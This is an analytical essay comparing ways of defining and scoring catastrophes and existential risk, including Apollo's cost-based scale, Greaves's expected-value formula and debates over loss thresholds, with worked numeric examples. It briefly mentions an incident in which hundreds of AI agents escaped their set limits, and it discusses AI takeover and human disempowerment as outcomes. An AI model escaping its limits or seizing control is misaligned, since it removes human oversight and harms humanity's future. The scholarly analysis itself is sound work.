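score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A loss of $1 scores 0, because the logarithm of 1 is 0, and a loss of $550 trillion scores 100. For the power failure, the logarithm of $30 billion is 10.48 and the logarithm of $550 trillion is 14.74, so the score is 100 × 10.48 / 14.74, or about 71.

| Event | Cost | Score |
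|---|---|---|
| Threshold for a national-level event | $1.4 billion | 62 |
| Scenario 1, power failure | $30 billion | 71 |
| Scenario 2, pandemic | $20 trillion | 90 |
| Scenario 5, extinction | $550 trillion | 100 |

Each tenfold rise in cost adds about 6.8 points, so each point means a cost about 40 percent higher. Extinction scores ten points above the pandemic, which makes its cost more than 27 times as large. The first 62 points cover Deviations. All 12 plotted scenarios score between 71 and 100, since the cheapest costs $30 billion, the same as the power failure.

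The researchers call the units arbitrary, and the scores depend on where the scale starts. If it started at $1,000 instead of $1, the power failure would score 64 instead of 71, and the pandemic would score 88. A score of 71 therefore does not mean that the power failure is 71 percent as bad as extinction.

The scores also depend heavily on the dollar value assigned to each death. The pandemic's $20 trillion excludes the value of the 50 million lives lost. At the Harm Severity Levels' rate of $10 million per death, the total would be $520 trillion, and a pandemic followed by full recovery would score 99.8. The $550 trillion for extinction is only about $69,000 for each person alive today. At $10 million each, extinction would score about 115 on a scale meant to stop at 100.

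### One estimate for two axes

The larger problem is that the researchers did not measure persistence. They used each scenario's cost estimate for both severity and persistence, so all 12 scenarios lie on a diagonal line and the graph contains no more information than a list of costs would.

Stix and colleagues defend the choice with evidence that longer blackouts, heatwaves, recessions and banking crises cost more. They accept that severity and persistence can differ, but consider them nearly equivalent for the scenarios they plotted. The scenarios also include little detail about how hard the harm would be to stop, so persistence would have been difficult to estimate separately.

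That evidence supports the claim that longer disasters tend to cost more than shorter ones of the same kind, but it doesn't let anyone infer persistence from cost. Suppose a trading system causes a crash that destroys $1 trillion in an hour and then stops by itself. Suppose also that a computer worm nobody can remove costs $50 billion a year for twenty years, also $1 trillion in total. Both events score 81 for persistence, although only the worm is hard to stop.

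Even a good measure of persistence would not show whether the damage was permanent. The researchers compare interrupting a harm to stopping a row of dominoes partway through its fall, which is different from standing the fallen ones back up. Yet they define Strict loss of control partly by the impossibility of recovery, which concerns whether damage can be undone. An event could be easy to stop and still leave permanent damage, and neither axis would measure that permanence.

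Requiring a cost estimate also left extinction as the only permanent outcome on Stix and colleagues' graph. They leave out human disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future, because it is too uncertain for their method. They also note that extinction may be over-represented because its cost is unusually easy to estimate.

Stagnation and permanent inequality have no natural score for a similar reason. Compared with the present, neither has an obvious cost, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. An economist could count the growth that stagnation prevents, but the total would soon exceed the top of the scale. If ten billion people each produce $50,000 a year, their total output is $500 trillion. If that output would otherwise have grown by 2 percent a year, the lost growth would total more than $550 trillion within ten years. Stagnation would then score as badly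 as extinction, but only because the economist had changed the baseline from the present to a future with growth.

The three classes are more useful than the scores because a government can prepare to contain a Bounded event, but only prevention would help with a Strict one. Apollo Research describes the taxonomy as "approximate rather than numerically sharp" and suggests that future work replace cost with a measure of health or wellbeing. Either could improve the severity axis, but persistence would still need its own measure, such as the time and resources needed to stop the harm.

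Using cost as the boundary also makes some warnings look minor. The Hugging Face break-in would be a Deviation unless its costs exceeded $1.4 billion, even though hundreds of agents had escaped the limits set for them. Stix and colleagues accept that some Deviations may be early signs of something worse, and that people may not notice when they lose control.

### Three descriptions and no total

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) includes the disempowerment that Apollo's graph leaves out, but doesn't try to put a price on it. The paper describes the state of humanity by biological survival, civilisational capacity and human agency. Civilisational capacity means the organisation, technology and institutions a society needs to sustain or rebuild itself. Agency means people's practical ability to influence important decisions and change the arrangements under which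 AI operates.

A permanent loss of any one of these can be existential under their definitions. Humans could be numerous, healthy and rich but unable to regain control over their future. They could also lose an enormous number of lives and still have a good chance of rebuilding. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore reject the number of deaths as a sufficient measure, and state that their three descriptions together are "not a numerical measure of existential severity".

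Keeping the three apart avoids having to decide how much freedom is worth a given number of lives, but it often leaves no way to rank two catastrophes. If one would permanently destroy industry and the other would permanently remove human control, a government with money to prevent only one couldn't use the framework to choose. It would still learn what each would destroy, which two nearly equal scores on Apollo's scale would not show.

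The framework also shows why a scale that starts with damage can miss a large part of the risk. Sienicki and Sienicki divide existential outcomes into those that involve a civilisation-scale catastrophe and those that don't. If such a catastrophe has a 5 percent chance of happening, and humanity then has a 90 percent chance of avoiding permanent loss, the chance of an existential outcome by this route is 0.5 percent. If there is also a 1 percent chance that people gradually and permanently lose control without a catastrophe, the total is 1.5 percent, and an analyst who looked only at catastrophes would miss two-thirds of it.

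Stagnation still doesn't fit easily, because people survive, their civilisation works, and they may have full control over their institutions. The unequal world's rating depends on whose agency counts. Nearly everyone has lost theirs, but a few thousand people still direct the future. Sienicki and Sienicki leave open how to account for the distribution of influence.

| Scenario | Bostrom's later grid | Colour scale, by size of catastrophe | Forum scale | Apollo score, both axes | Survival, capacity and agency |
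|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Power failure | Local, endurable for most | Too small | 0 | 71 | No permanent loss |
| 2. Pandemic, then full recovery | Global, endurable for most | Too small | 0 | 90 | No permanent loss |
| 3. Permanent stagnation | Pan-generational, severity disputed | No category | No level | None | No clear loss |
| 4. Permanent inequality | Pan-generational, severity disputed | No category | No level | None | Agency lost for nearly everyone |
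| 5. Extinction | Pan-generational, crushing | Human extinction | 4 | 100 | All lost |

Scenarios 3 and 4 are permanent by definition. In real cases, Sienicki and Sienicki set a demanding standard for calling a loss permanent, which is that an analyst has to explain why every realistic path to recovery is closed. A century without recovery is not enough, because the society may still recover later, and neither is a low estimated chance of recovery.

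People who agree on the damage can still disagree about whether a collapse would be permanent. In the comments on *Levels of global catastrophes*, one person argued that survivors of almost any disaster would be back to at least 17th-century technology within a few years, because even a village could maintain simple tools and build a machine shop. Another expected survivors to live by scavenging for decades while manufacturing skills disappeared, and pointed out that most of the easily mined ores had already been used up. A collapse that would be temporary under the first forecast could be permanent under the second, even with the same number of deaths.

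## What makes a catastrophe existential

An existential catastrophe is premature human extinction or any other event that destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had. Most researchers would include a pandemic that humanity survived but that destroyed industry forever, because most of that value would be lost. "Could have had" might refer to the future that would otherwise have followed, the average of the likely futures, or the best possible future. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) tests definitions of each kind against awkward cases, where they give different results.

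An existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe, but people often use "existential risk" for both. A forum post, *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, quotes a study that gives certain pandemics a one-in-ten-thousand chance of "causing an existential risk", which literally means a chance of creating a risk of catastrophe.

### Extinction alone

Greaves adjusts the simplest definition, human extinction, in two ways. First, the extinction has to be premature, since humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will one day be unable to support life. Second, species and location shouldn't matter, because nothing terrible need have happened if people's distant descendants evolved into a new species, or had settled other planets by the time Earth became uninhabitable. The adjusted definition is the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient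 life that originated on Earth. Greaves adds that even an AI takeover that ended humanity need not be a catastrophe if the AI itself was intelligent and sentient, or if it created large numbers of other beings with good lives.

*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) describes a case that poses a problem for this definition. A totalitarian regime takes over the world and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture for decades and everyone dies. If only extinction counts, the existential catastrophe is the eruption. But the regime did most of the damage when it took power, because after that humanity could only survive under it until some disaster killed everyone.

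Other disasters could be similarly bad without causing extinction. Greaves's examples include a nuclear war after which advanced civilisation never returns, and climate change that permanently reduces the number of people Earth can support. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a superintelligent AI that takes control and creates a nearly worthless future but keeps some humans alive, much as humans conserve giant pandas.

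Cotton-Barratt and Ord still recommend the phrase "extinction risk" when extinction is all that someone means, since everybody understands it.

### Value that is actually lost

A broader definition can include anything about as bad as extinction. In the first version Greaves considers, an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. She takes that value to be whatever would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. It includes humanity's effects on other animals, but not the happiness of distant aliens whose lives humanity doesn't affect.

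This version depends on what actually happens, so nobody can be sure in advance which events qualify. If a world dictatorship looked permanent but collapsed after ten years, the takeover wouldn't have been an existential catastrophe. Greaves doesn't treat this as a fatal problem. People can still estimate the chance that a takeover would destroy most of the future, and try to reduce it.

Her more troubling case begins with someone helping a stranger across the road. The encounter slightly changes the stranger's day, which changes who meets whom and which children are born. A century later, a person who would otherwise never have existed sets up a permanent world dictatorship. Helping the stranger brought about an enormous loss, so it was an existential catastrophe by this definition.

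Greaves finds that result a little strange but possibly harmless. Refusing to help was just as likely to lead to disaster in some other unforeseeable way, so the definition gives nobody a reason to stop helping strangers.

One way to exclude the road-crossing is to count only the harm that is part of the event itself, as drowning was part of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. But that would also exclude central examples such as extinction, because most of the value extinction destroys lies in the centuries that would have followed. Another option is to require that the loss be reasonably predictable from the event. Greaves thinks that anyone who adds this requirement might as well define the loss in terms of expected value.

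### Expected value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord had already proposed that definition, under which an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. They arrived at it by considering a second totalitarian regime, from which humanity has a slight chance of escaping. This takeover still seems to be an existential catastrophe, since people have the same reasons to prevent it as the first. But if humanity does escape and recover, a definition that requires permanent loss would exclude it.

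Under a definition based on expected value, the takeover is an existential catastrophe because it makes a good future much less likely, and a later escape doesn't change that. The escape is a separate event, an existential eucatastrophe, which restores the expected value that the takeover removed.

Greaves makes the test more precise. An event qualifies if it removes more than a certain fraction, α, of the expected value that immediate, painless extinction would remove. If C is the event, X is that kind of extinction and EV is the expected value of the future, then C is an existential catastrophe if:

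EV(now) − EV(given C) > α × [EV(now) − EV(given X)]

Greaves suggests that α might be 90 percent, although 50 percent would also be reasonable. Specifying that the extinction is painless excludes the suffering of dying people from the measure, which is meant to cover only the value of the future.

Both sides of the formula are differences, so it doesn't matter where the scale of value has its zero. An interval scale, like degrees Celsius, is enough, but a ranking of futures alone would not be, because the test compares the sizes of two losses.

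A worked example shows how a small chance of escape affects the result. The numbers are invented for illustration and are not Greaves's. Suppose humanity currently faces three possible futures, scored so that extinction is 0:

| Future | Probability | Value | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| A poor future | 30% | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| A very good future | 50% | 1 | 0.50 |
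| Expected value | | | 0.53 |

A dictatorship then takes over the world. If it lasts, the future is worth 0.02. There is a 1 percent chance that people overthrow it and return to today's prospects, worth 0.53. The new expected value is 0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.53, or about 0.025. The takeover has removed 0.505 of the original 0.53, a loss of 95 percent. It therefore counts as an existential catastrophe whether α is 50 or 90 percent.

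A less severe regime might not qualify. If life under the dictatorship were worth 0.2 instead of 0.02, the expected value would be about 0.203 and the loss 62 percent. That loss would count as existential if α is 50 percent, but not if α is 90 percent.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord note that one regime can cause two existential catastrophes, first by taking over and again if people later lose their remaining chance of escape. If life under the dictatorship is worth nothing, the expected value after the takeover is 0.01 × 0.53 = 0.0053, all of it from the chance of escape. Losing that chance removes 100 percent of the remaining value, so by this test it is as much an existential catastrophe as the takeover, although it destroys only about a hundredth as much value. "Existential" therefore describes the share of the remaining future that an event destroys, and two existential catastrophes can differ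 enormously in absolute size.

The definition also explains why the pandemic in Scenario 2 isn't existential. Even if people had thought beforehand that an outbreak of that size had a 1 percent chance of leading to extinction and would otherwise leave humanity's prospects unchanged, it would have removed only 1 percent of the expected value.

### A catastrophe and the news of one

Expected value depends on probabilities, which change when people learn things. In Greaves's "secret lock-in" case, a totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world. Most people hope to overthrow it within their lifetimes, but powerful AI has made the regime permanent, and only its inner circle knows this. It is unclear whether everyone else finding out would count as an existential catastrophe.

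Suppose people give the regime a 10 percent chance of being permanent. Using the earlier numbers, the future's expected value is 0.02 if the dictatorship is permanent and 0.53 if people will overthrow it, so the overall expected value is 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.53 = 0.479. A leaked document then shows that the regime is permanent, and the expected value drops to 0.02, a loss of 96 percent. The leak only revealed something that had already happened, as a positive test reveals a disease without causing it, yet the leak seems to be an existential catastrophe.

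The mistake comes from putting the event into the formula by conditioning, the ordinary way of updating probabilities on new information. Conditioning estimates how good the future is, given that the leak happened. Greaves prefers counterfactual imaging, which estimates how good the future would be if something made the leak happen, with everything before it unchanged. A leak doesn't make a regime permanent, so imaging keeps the chance of permanence at 10 percent and the expected value at 0.479, and the leak causes no loss.

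Philosophers use the same distinction in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a choice that is good evidence of a prize but does nothing to cause it. People who think this evidence is enough reason to make the choice might accept conditioning here as well. Greaves admits that calling the discovery a catastrophe might do little practical harm, because the only way to make the bad news less likely would be to make good news about the regime less likely too.

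Imaging can still give the wrong answer if someone describes the event too loosely. On the evidence available to ordinary people, imaging on "a dictatorship takes over" lowers the expected value only from 0.53 to 0.479, or by about 10 percent, while imaging on "a permanent dictatorship takes over" lowers it to 0.02. The takeover therefore counts as the existential catastrophe only if the event being assessed includes its permanence.

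A further difficulty arises when people already know about the catastrophe they are assessing. If a permanent dictatorship had taken over in 2010 and everyone knew, the probabilities in 2023 would already reflect it, so putting the takeover into the formula would change nothing. Greaves therefore uses the probabilities from before the takeover. This makes the takeover an existential catastrophe relative to 2010, even if it isn't one relative to 2023.

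Cotton-Barratt and Ord avoid this by using objective probabilities, which don't depend on what anyone knows. The objective chance of escape falls when the regime becomes permanent, and the leak doesn't change it. But it is hard to say what objective probabilities are. If the laws of physics fix everything in advance, the actual future always had a probability of 1, so no event can lower the expected value.

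Greaves replies that there are also chances at a larger scale. A fair coin has a one-in-two chance of landing heads even if physics determines every toss, and President Kennedy could sensibly put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". But psychology, biology and political science might each give a different chance for the same event. It's unclear which to use, so she leans towards probabilities based on the available evidence, but accepts that others could reasonably choose differently.

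### What "potential" means

Most writers on existential risk define it in terms of potential rather than expected value. Bostrom's 2002 definition covered events that would wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or drastically and permanently limit its potential. His 2013 version refers to the premature extinction of such life or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The word "desirable" matters because a civilisation could spread across the galaxy and still be miserable. *Beyond Existential Risk* still used the 2013 version in 2026.

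Bostrom's 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, also lists four classes of existential catastrophe. It defines them in terms of technological maturity, which roughly means having nearly all the productive capacity and control over nature that is physically achievable.

1. Human extinction: humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity.
2. Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches it.
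3. Flawed realisation: humanity reaches it, but in a way that is dismally and irreversibly flawed.
4. Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches it with good prospects, and later developments permanently ruin them.

Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He groups the outcomes by what becomes permanent: a world without people, a world without civilisation, or a world whose civilisation survives in a terrible form. Ord's scheme would class a permanent dictatorship as a dystopia, while Bostrom's could class it as stagnation or flawed realisation, depending on how far technology had advanced.

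Ord dates a catastrophe to the point of no return. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes him on climate change, where people might make a disaster unavoidable long before it arrives. By the same reasoning, the catastrophe in Cotton-Barratt and Ord's first example happens at the takeover, not the eruption.

Ord deliberately doesn't define exactly how the set of possible futures determines humanity's potential. Greaves considers three ways to fill the gap.

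If humanity's potential means the value of the best future that is still possible, then not even extinction would destroy it, because almost nothing becomes strictly impossible. A random quantum fluctuation could in principle put humanity back together atom by atom.

Greaves gives a more realistic example, the "dictatorship with narrow escape hatch", a regime that people have about a 1 percent chance of overthrowing. In the worked example, escape could still lead to a future worth 1. The best possible future is therefore as good as it was before the takeover, so humanity has lost no potential on this reading, although the expected value of its future has fallen by 95 percent. Excluding such remote possibilities requires probabilities to decide which ones are remote, and once probabilities matter, the natural next step is to weight every future by how likely it is, which gives expected value,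 the second reading.

A third reading of humanity's potential, which Ord also considers, is the expected value of the future if humanity acts as well as it can. Greaves rejects it because many catastrophes would be catastrophic precisely because people wouldn't act well. For example, hereditary rulers might be able to free everyone tomorrow but never do so. On this reading, humanity's potential would be intact because the best course of action would still lead to a good future, even though nobody would ever benefit from that potential.

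Greaves concludes that "potential", properly understood, is equivalent to expected value, and that "expected value" would be the clearer term. She says her argument isn't conclusive, and other readings are possible. Potential could, for instance, be the value of the best future with at least a 10 percent chance of happening. A dictatorship that humanity had only a slim chance of escaping would then count as an existential catastrophe. But the cut-off would be arbitrary, and an event that lowered the chance of a wonderful future from 90 percent to 11 percent wouldn't reduce humanity's potential.

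### Whether the loss must be permanent

Bostrom's definition requires permanent destruction, but the formula has no such condition. Greaves shows the difference with a deliberately unrealistic case. A powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century and tortures them for their whole lives. The victims have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 the world goes back to normal.

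Suppose the future is worth 100, 10 of it before 2200 and 90 afterwards. If the victims' lives add −100, the total falls to zero, as it would if everyone died painlessly today. This therefore counts as an existential catastrophe under the formula, even though people living after 2200 have the same prospects they would have had anyway.

Greaves would exclude the case by requiring the loss to be permanent. She prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that brings about the permanent loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value. Her reason is practical, since the disasters that worry researchers all reduce the value of the whole future, and none is a brief episode of suffering large enough to outweigh that value. But excluding the sadist's actions from the definition doesn't make them any less bad. If someone gained the power to do this, preventing it would deserve as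 much effort as preventing extinction.

Adding "permanent" also risks bringing back the problem of the regime that people might escape. If permanence depends on how history turns out, a successful escape would mean that the takeover had never been an existential catastrophe. Judging permanence by expected value at the time of the takeover avoids this. Escape is unlikely at that point, so the expected value of the future is much lower from any later date onwards. In the sadist's case, the expected value from 2200 onwards is unchanged, so the loss is not permanent.

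The definitions classify the five scenarios as follows:

| Scenario | Extinction alone | Permanent loss of expected value | Bostrom's four classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Power failure | No | No | None |
| 2. Pandemic, then full recovery | No | No | None |
| 3. Permanent stagnation | No | Depends on how good the future would otherwise have been | Permanent stagnation |
| 4. Permanent inequality | No | Depends on how much value the unequal world has | Possibly flawed realisation |
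| 5. Extinction | Yes | Yes, if humanity's future has positive expected value | Human extinction |

The name of Bostrom's second class seems to fit Scenario 3, but he also requires the loss of potential to be drastic. Someone who thinks that ten billion people living comfortably at any one time is nearly as good as the future can get would not call the scenario a catastrophe.

### Views on which extinction is not so bad

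Using extinction as the yardstick assumes that extinction would be enormously bad, which Greaves accepts is controversial. The assumption follows naturally from the total view in population ethics, which measures an outcome's value by adding up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. It is much less clear on person-affecting views, on which people who never come to exist lose nothing. Some people give much greater weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness. Others think humans do so much harm to animals that an early extinction would be good on balance.

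The formula fails on such views. If extinction would involve no loss of value, the right-hand side is zero, and any event that made the future even slightly worse would be an existential catastrophe. If extinction would be an improvement, the right-hand side is negative, and some events that made the future slightly better would qualify too.

Greaves replies that people with these views would still want a term for the very worst outcomes, and would probably apply it to a totalitarian takeover, but would need a different benchmark. Someone who thinks extinction would be good for animals could, for example, consider only the value of human lives and use the amount of that value that extinction would destroy. She doesn't offer a general replacement, because the right one depends on why a person thinks extinction isn't so bad. The concept therefore survives without a common measure, and two people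 could agree that a takeover would be existential while comparing it with quite different losses.

*Democratising Risk* objects more broadly that any definition based on lost value ties the whole field to one group's values. It recommends studying extinction and global catastrophes separately from the ethics of extinction and of different forms of society. Such a field might define existential catastrophe without reference to good or bad.

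Greaves doubts that a purely descriptive definition would help much. The only ones in use are based on extinction, and they leave out permanent dictatorship and unrecovered collapse. With a value-based definition, people agree that existential catastrophes are terrible but disagree about which events qualify. A descriptive definition would settle which events qualify, but people would then disagree about how bad those events were. She suggests using values to choose which scenarios deserve attention and then studying those scenarios in more neutral terms.

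That division of labour works for questions like whether an engineered virus could kill everyone, which biologists can investigate without deciding what makes a future good. It works less well for stagnation and permanent inequality. Economists and political scientists could describe both in detail, including how long they would last and who would hold power, without being able to say whether either was a catastrophe.

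## Where a large loss becomes an existential one

Under Greaves's formula, an event is existential if it destroys more than a certain share, α, of the future's expected value. Nobody has shown that one value of α is correct. Proposals range from about 10 percent to 90 percent, so a future in which people live comfortably but miss much of what they could have had may or may not count as an existential loss, depending on the value chosen.

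### How much has to be lost

Greaves allows a threshold of either 90 or 50 percent, and thinks the definition should be vague because the concept is. Cotton-Barratt and Ord wrote only of "a large fraction" of expected value. A blog post, *A bit of existential hope for Christmas (and beyond)*, restated their definition as the loss of "most" expected value, which would mean anything over half.

Ord also leaves the threshold vague in *The Precipice*. But in a passage quoted by *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, he writes that after such a catastrophe "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". The second half of that phrase is stricter than the first. If 60 percent of humanity's potential is lost, the greater part is gone, but the remaining 40 percent is not "very little". The stricter half suggests a threshold close to 90 percent. *Clarifying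 existential risks and existential catastrophes* would make the stricter standard explicit by defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of "the vast majority" of humanity's potential.

The lowest figure comes from Rob Bensinger, who in a 2021 survey asked people working on long-term AI risk how likely the future was to be "drastically less" valuable than it could have been. When a reader asked how much less that was, Bensinger replied that losing 10 percent of humanity's potential would be an existential catastrophe, and that losing 0.1 percent would be very bad but not quite existential. If there could be 100 trillion future lives, even a 0.1 percent loss amounts to 100 billion of them, more than twelve times the number of people alive today.

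Bensinger based the 10 percent figure on Bostrom's early definition, which refers to events that "drastically curtail" humanity's potential. Others in the discussion thought a drastic reduction would leave a tenth of the value or less. After looking at Bostrom's later work, which describes a flawed future as achieving only a small fraction of what was possible, Bensinger agreed that Bostrom's meaning was close to Ord's. He still found a lower threshold more useful, and suggested that losses of 5 percent or more might need their own name, "hyperastronomical catastrophe".

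### Looking for a natural line

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument for a sharp line between a large loss and an existential one. As The New York Review of Books recounts, he compared world peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. Parfit guessed that most people would see a bigger moral difference between peace and the war that kills 99 percent than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because killing the last 1 percent would also destroy humanity's future.

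That argument puts the line at extinction and depends on the survivors of the first war being able to rebuild. If they might not, extinction is a less clear dividing line. Bensinger sees a practical break between a disaster that kills 40 percent of people and one that kills 90 percent, because extinction or permanent collapse seems much more likely after the second. He sees no similar break between losing 40 percent and losing 90 percent of the future's value, either in the consequences or in the kinds of event that would cause such losses.

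The difference is justified because a death toll doesn't include later consequences. A slightly higher toll could tip a society into a collapse that does far more harm than the extra deaths themselves. An estimate of lost future value already counts all later consequences, including any collapse, so each additional percentage point lost is as bad as the one before.

A threshold could still be useful if few futures were near it. Bostrom has argued that the concept of existential risk works best when the likely futures fall into two distinct groups, very good and very bad. If nearly every future achieves either less than 5 percent or more than 95 percent of the possible value, almost all futures will be classified the same way under thresholds of 50 and 90 percent. Bensinger left the survey question vague partly because anyone who expects a failure with advanced AI to lose at least 98 percent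 of the future's value has no need to choose between thresholds of 50 and 80 percent.

*Beyond Existential Risk* argues that futures probably won't divide so neatly. An immortal dictator with total control could want almost anything, so the resulting society could be anywhere from dreadful to superb. Different groups might also divide up space and keep their shares permanently. If one group controlled 30 percent of all resources and used them as well as possible, while the others produced almost nothing of value, the future would achieve about 30 percent of its potential value. A slightly larger share for that group would make the future slightly better.

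Readers of *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of the same argument, objected that if space is divided among a vast number of groups instead of a few, their differences will average out. The total value would then be similar in most futures and hard to influence, so avoiding extinction before the division would matter most. This seems right if the groups' values are independent of one another, but not if they all inherit the same mistake.

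The other objection was that the two-group picture only has to be approximately true. Most of the ways humanity could get permanently stuck might leave less than 10 percent of the value the future would otherwise have had, and each of those would be an existential catastrophe even at the strictest threshold. The reader who raised this objection accepted that there would be exceptions, such as an even split of the universe between a civilisation that uses it well and one that doesn't. How common such exceptions are is a matter of judgement, since neither side has data.

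### Why keep the word for the worst losses

Some arguments for a high threshold are about communication. "Existential" suggests a threat to humanity's existence, and newcomers often take it to mean extinction. Using it for a 10 percent loss would mislead them further. Keeping the term narrow also makes clear how bad the cases it covers are. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* warns against "concept creep", in which people start applying the word to disasters that fall far short of destroying humanity's potential.

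Ord gives a more substantial reason. Existential risks "allow no second chances", so the institutions that guard against them must never fail. That is why his book sets aside even a new dark age, if humanity could recover from it. But this argument depends on the loss being permanent rather than on its size, since people could no more learn from a permanent loss of 30 percent and then recover it than they could with a loss of 95 percent.

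None of these reasons implies that a 40 percent loss is less than half as bad as an 80 percent loss. A threshold is useful for choosing a book's subject or wording a warning, but it discards information when people compare losses. One reader of Bensinger's survey suggested asking what fraction of the future's value people expect to be lost, or how likely they think a loss of more than 1, 10, 50, 90 and 99 percent is. People who disagree about what "existential" means could then use the same answers to either question.

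### Trajectory changes

A trajectory change is a lasting change in how good the future is. Some writers count existential catastrophes as extreme examples and call smaller losses "non-existential trajectory changes". A proposal from the discussion of Bensinger's survey would include losses of roughly 5 to 90 percent in this smaller category. *Past and future trajectory changes* uses "trajectory change" more narrowly, for improvements to the long-term future made other than by preventing an existential catastrophe.

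In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord represents the trajectory as a curve showing how much value humanity has at each moment. The area under the curve is the value of the whole future, and the area between an old curve and a new one is the value of the change. By this measure, a moderate but permanent flaw can be as bad as going extinct 50,000 years early. Suppose humanity would otherwise last 10,000 centuries and produce one unit of value in each. Making every century 5 percent worse would lose 500 units, the same as extinction 500 centuries early.

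In a comment on *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, the philosopher William MacAskill objects that the term "existential risk" blurs the distinction between making humanity's future last longer and making it better. Either would improve the future, because its value equals its average value over time multiplied by its duration. A 20 percent existential risk can mean a more than 80 percent chance of survival, because the 20 percent may include futures in which humanity survives in a terrible state.

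A loss well below any proposed threshold can outweigh a reduction in existential risk. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of governments deciding whether to form a strong world government to stop terrorists from using advanced bioweapons. Forming one would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 percent to zero, but it would also permanently lock in more authoritarian control and less diversity, making the future 5 percent worse at all times.

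The paper divides the effect of such an action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. With b for the status quo and x for the action:

change in expected value = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

The first term is the action's "existential impact" and the second is its "trajectory impact". Suppose the future is worth 1 if humanity avoids catastrophe under the status quo. The world government's existential impact is then 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, and its trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05. The total is −0.04, so the world government makes the future worse overall even though it removes the risk of extinction. If the threshold for an existential catastrophe were low enough to include a 5% loss, the world government would itself be one, but the total would still be −0.04 because the threshold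 affects only how people label the loss.

### The same future from different starting points

Two people who agree on the threshold and on how good a future would be can still disagree about whether that future is a catastrophe if they had different expectations beforehand. The table compares a permanent future worth 0.1, on a scale where extinction is worth 0 and a very good future is worth 1, with three invented sets of prospects. The first set was used earlier to illustrate Greaves's formula.

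| Prospects beforehand | Expected value beforehand | Change if 0.1 becomes permanent | Shortfall from the very good future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% at 0, 30% at 0.1, 50% at 1 | 0.53 | −81% | 90% |
| 20% at 0, 75% at 0.1, 5% at 1 | 0.125 | −20% | 90% |
| 50% at 0, 49% at 0.1, 1% at 1 | 0.059 | +69% | 90% |

In the first row, locking in the poor future is an existential catastrophe if α is 50 percent but not if α is 90 percent. In the second row, it is not an existential catastrophe at either threshold. Humanity loses a 5 percent chance of something much better, which lowers expected value by 0.045, but also avoids a 20 percent chance of extinction, which raises it by 0.02. In the third row, prospects were so bad that the same future is an improvement.

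The more pessimistic people are, the fewer events they will class as existential catastrophes. This makes sense for decisions, since an event can't take away value that nobody had much chance of getting. It also means that a gradual decline can avoid being classed as existential even when the total loss is large. If the expected value falls from 0.53 to 0.30, then to 0.17 and then to 0.10, each step removes between 41 and 44 percent of what was left. No step meets a threshold of 50 percent, but together they remove 81 percent of the original expected value. An analyst can avoid this problem by treating the whole decline as one event, but then has to decide when it began.

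Measuring from the best available future avoids both problems, because the shortfall is 90 percent whatever people expected. *"Disappointing Futures" Might Be As Important As Existential Risks* uses this kind of baseline. It argues that if humanity avoids extinction, collapse and dystopia but still falls well short of its potential, the result would be nearly as bad as an existential catastrophe by comparison with that potential. Ord's use of "potential" can have a similar result. He writes that if humanity's potential far exceeds the current state of civilisation, anything that locked in the current state would be an existential catastrophe.

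This baseline is a good measure of how much room there is for improvement, but a poor measure of the damage done by a particular event, because it doesn't isolate what the event changes. In the second row of the table, humanity's expected future is already 87.5 percent short of the very good one before anything happens, so someone using a threshold of 50 percent would have to call those ordinary prospects catastrophic.

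### Gains on the same scale

In the second row, making the very good future certain would raise expected value from 0.125 to 1, an increase of 0.875, or seven times the original amount. An event that did this would be an existential eucatastrophe, which Greaves defines as one that raises expected value by an amount comparable to, or greater than, what the future was already worth. Cotton-Barratt and Ord took the word "eucatastrophe" from J. R. R. Tolkien, who coined it for the sudden happy turn near the end of a fairy tale. They call the chance of such an event "existential hope".

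They think the origin of life was probably one, because the expected value of Earth's future may have become much greater once life existed. The same may be true of multicellular life and intelligence, if neither was inevitable. Greaves adds the industrial revolution as a plausible past example, and lists settling space, human enhancement and "friendly" advanced AI as possible future ones.

Missing a great future can be seen as a catastrophe or as a failure to gain, and Greaves explains when the two descriptions are equivalent. Suppose a great future has probability p, and being certain of it is better by D than having no chance of it. Securing it adds (1 − p) × D to expected value, and ruling it out removes p × D. If p is one-half, the gain and the loss are equal. In the first row of the table, each is 0.47, or 89 percent of the original expected value. Anything that makes the great future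 more likely therefore both reduces existential risk and increases existential hope.

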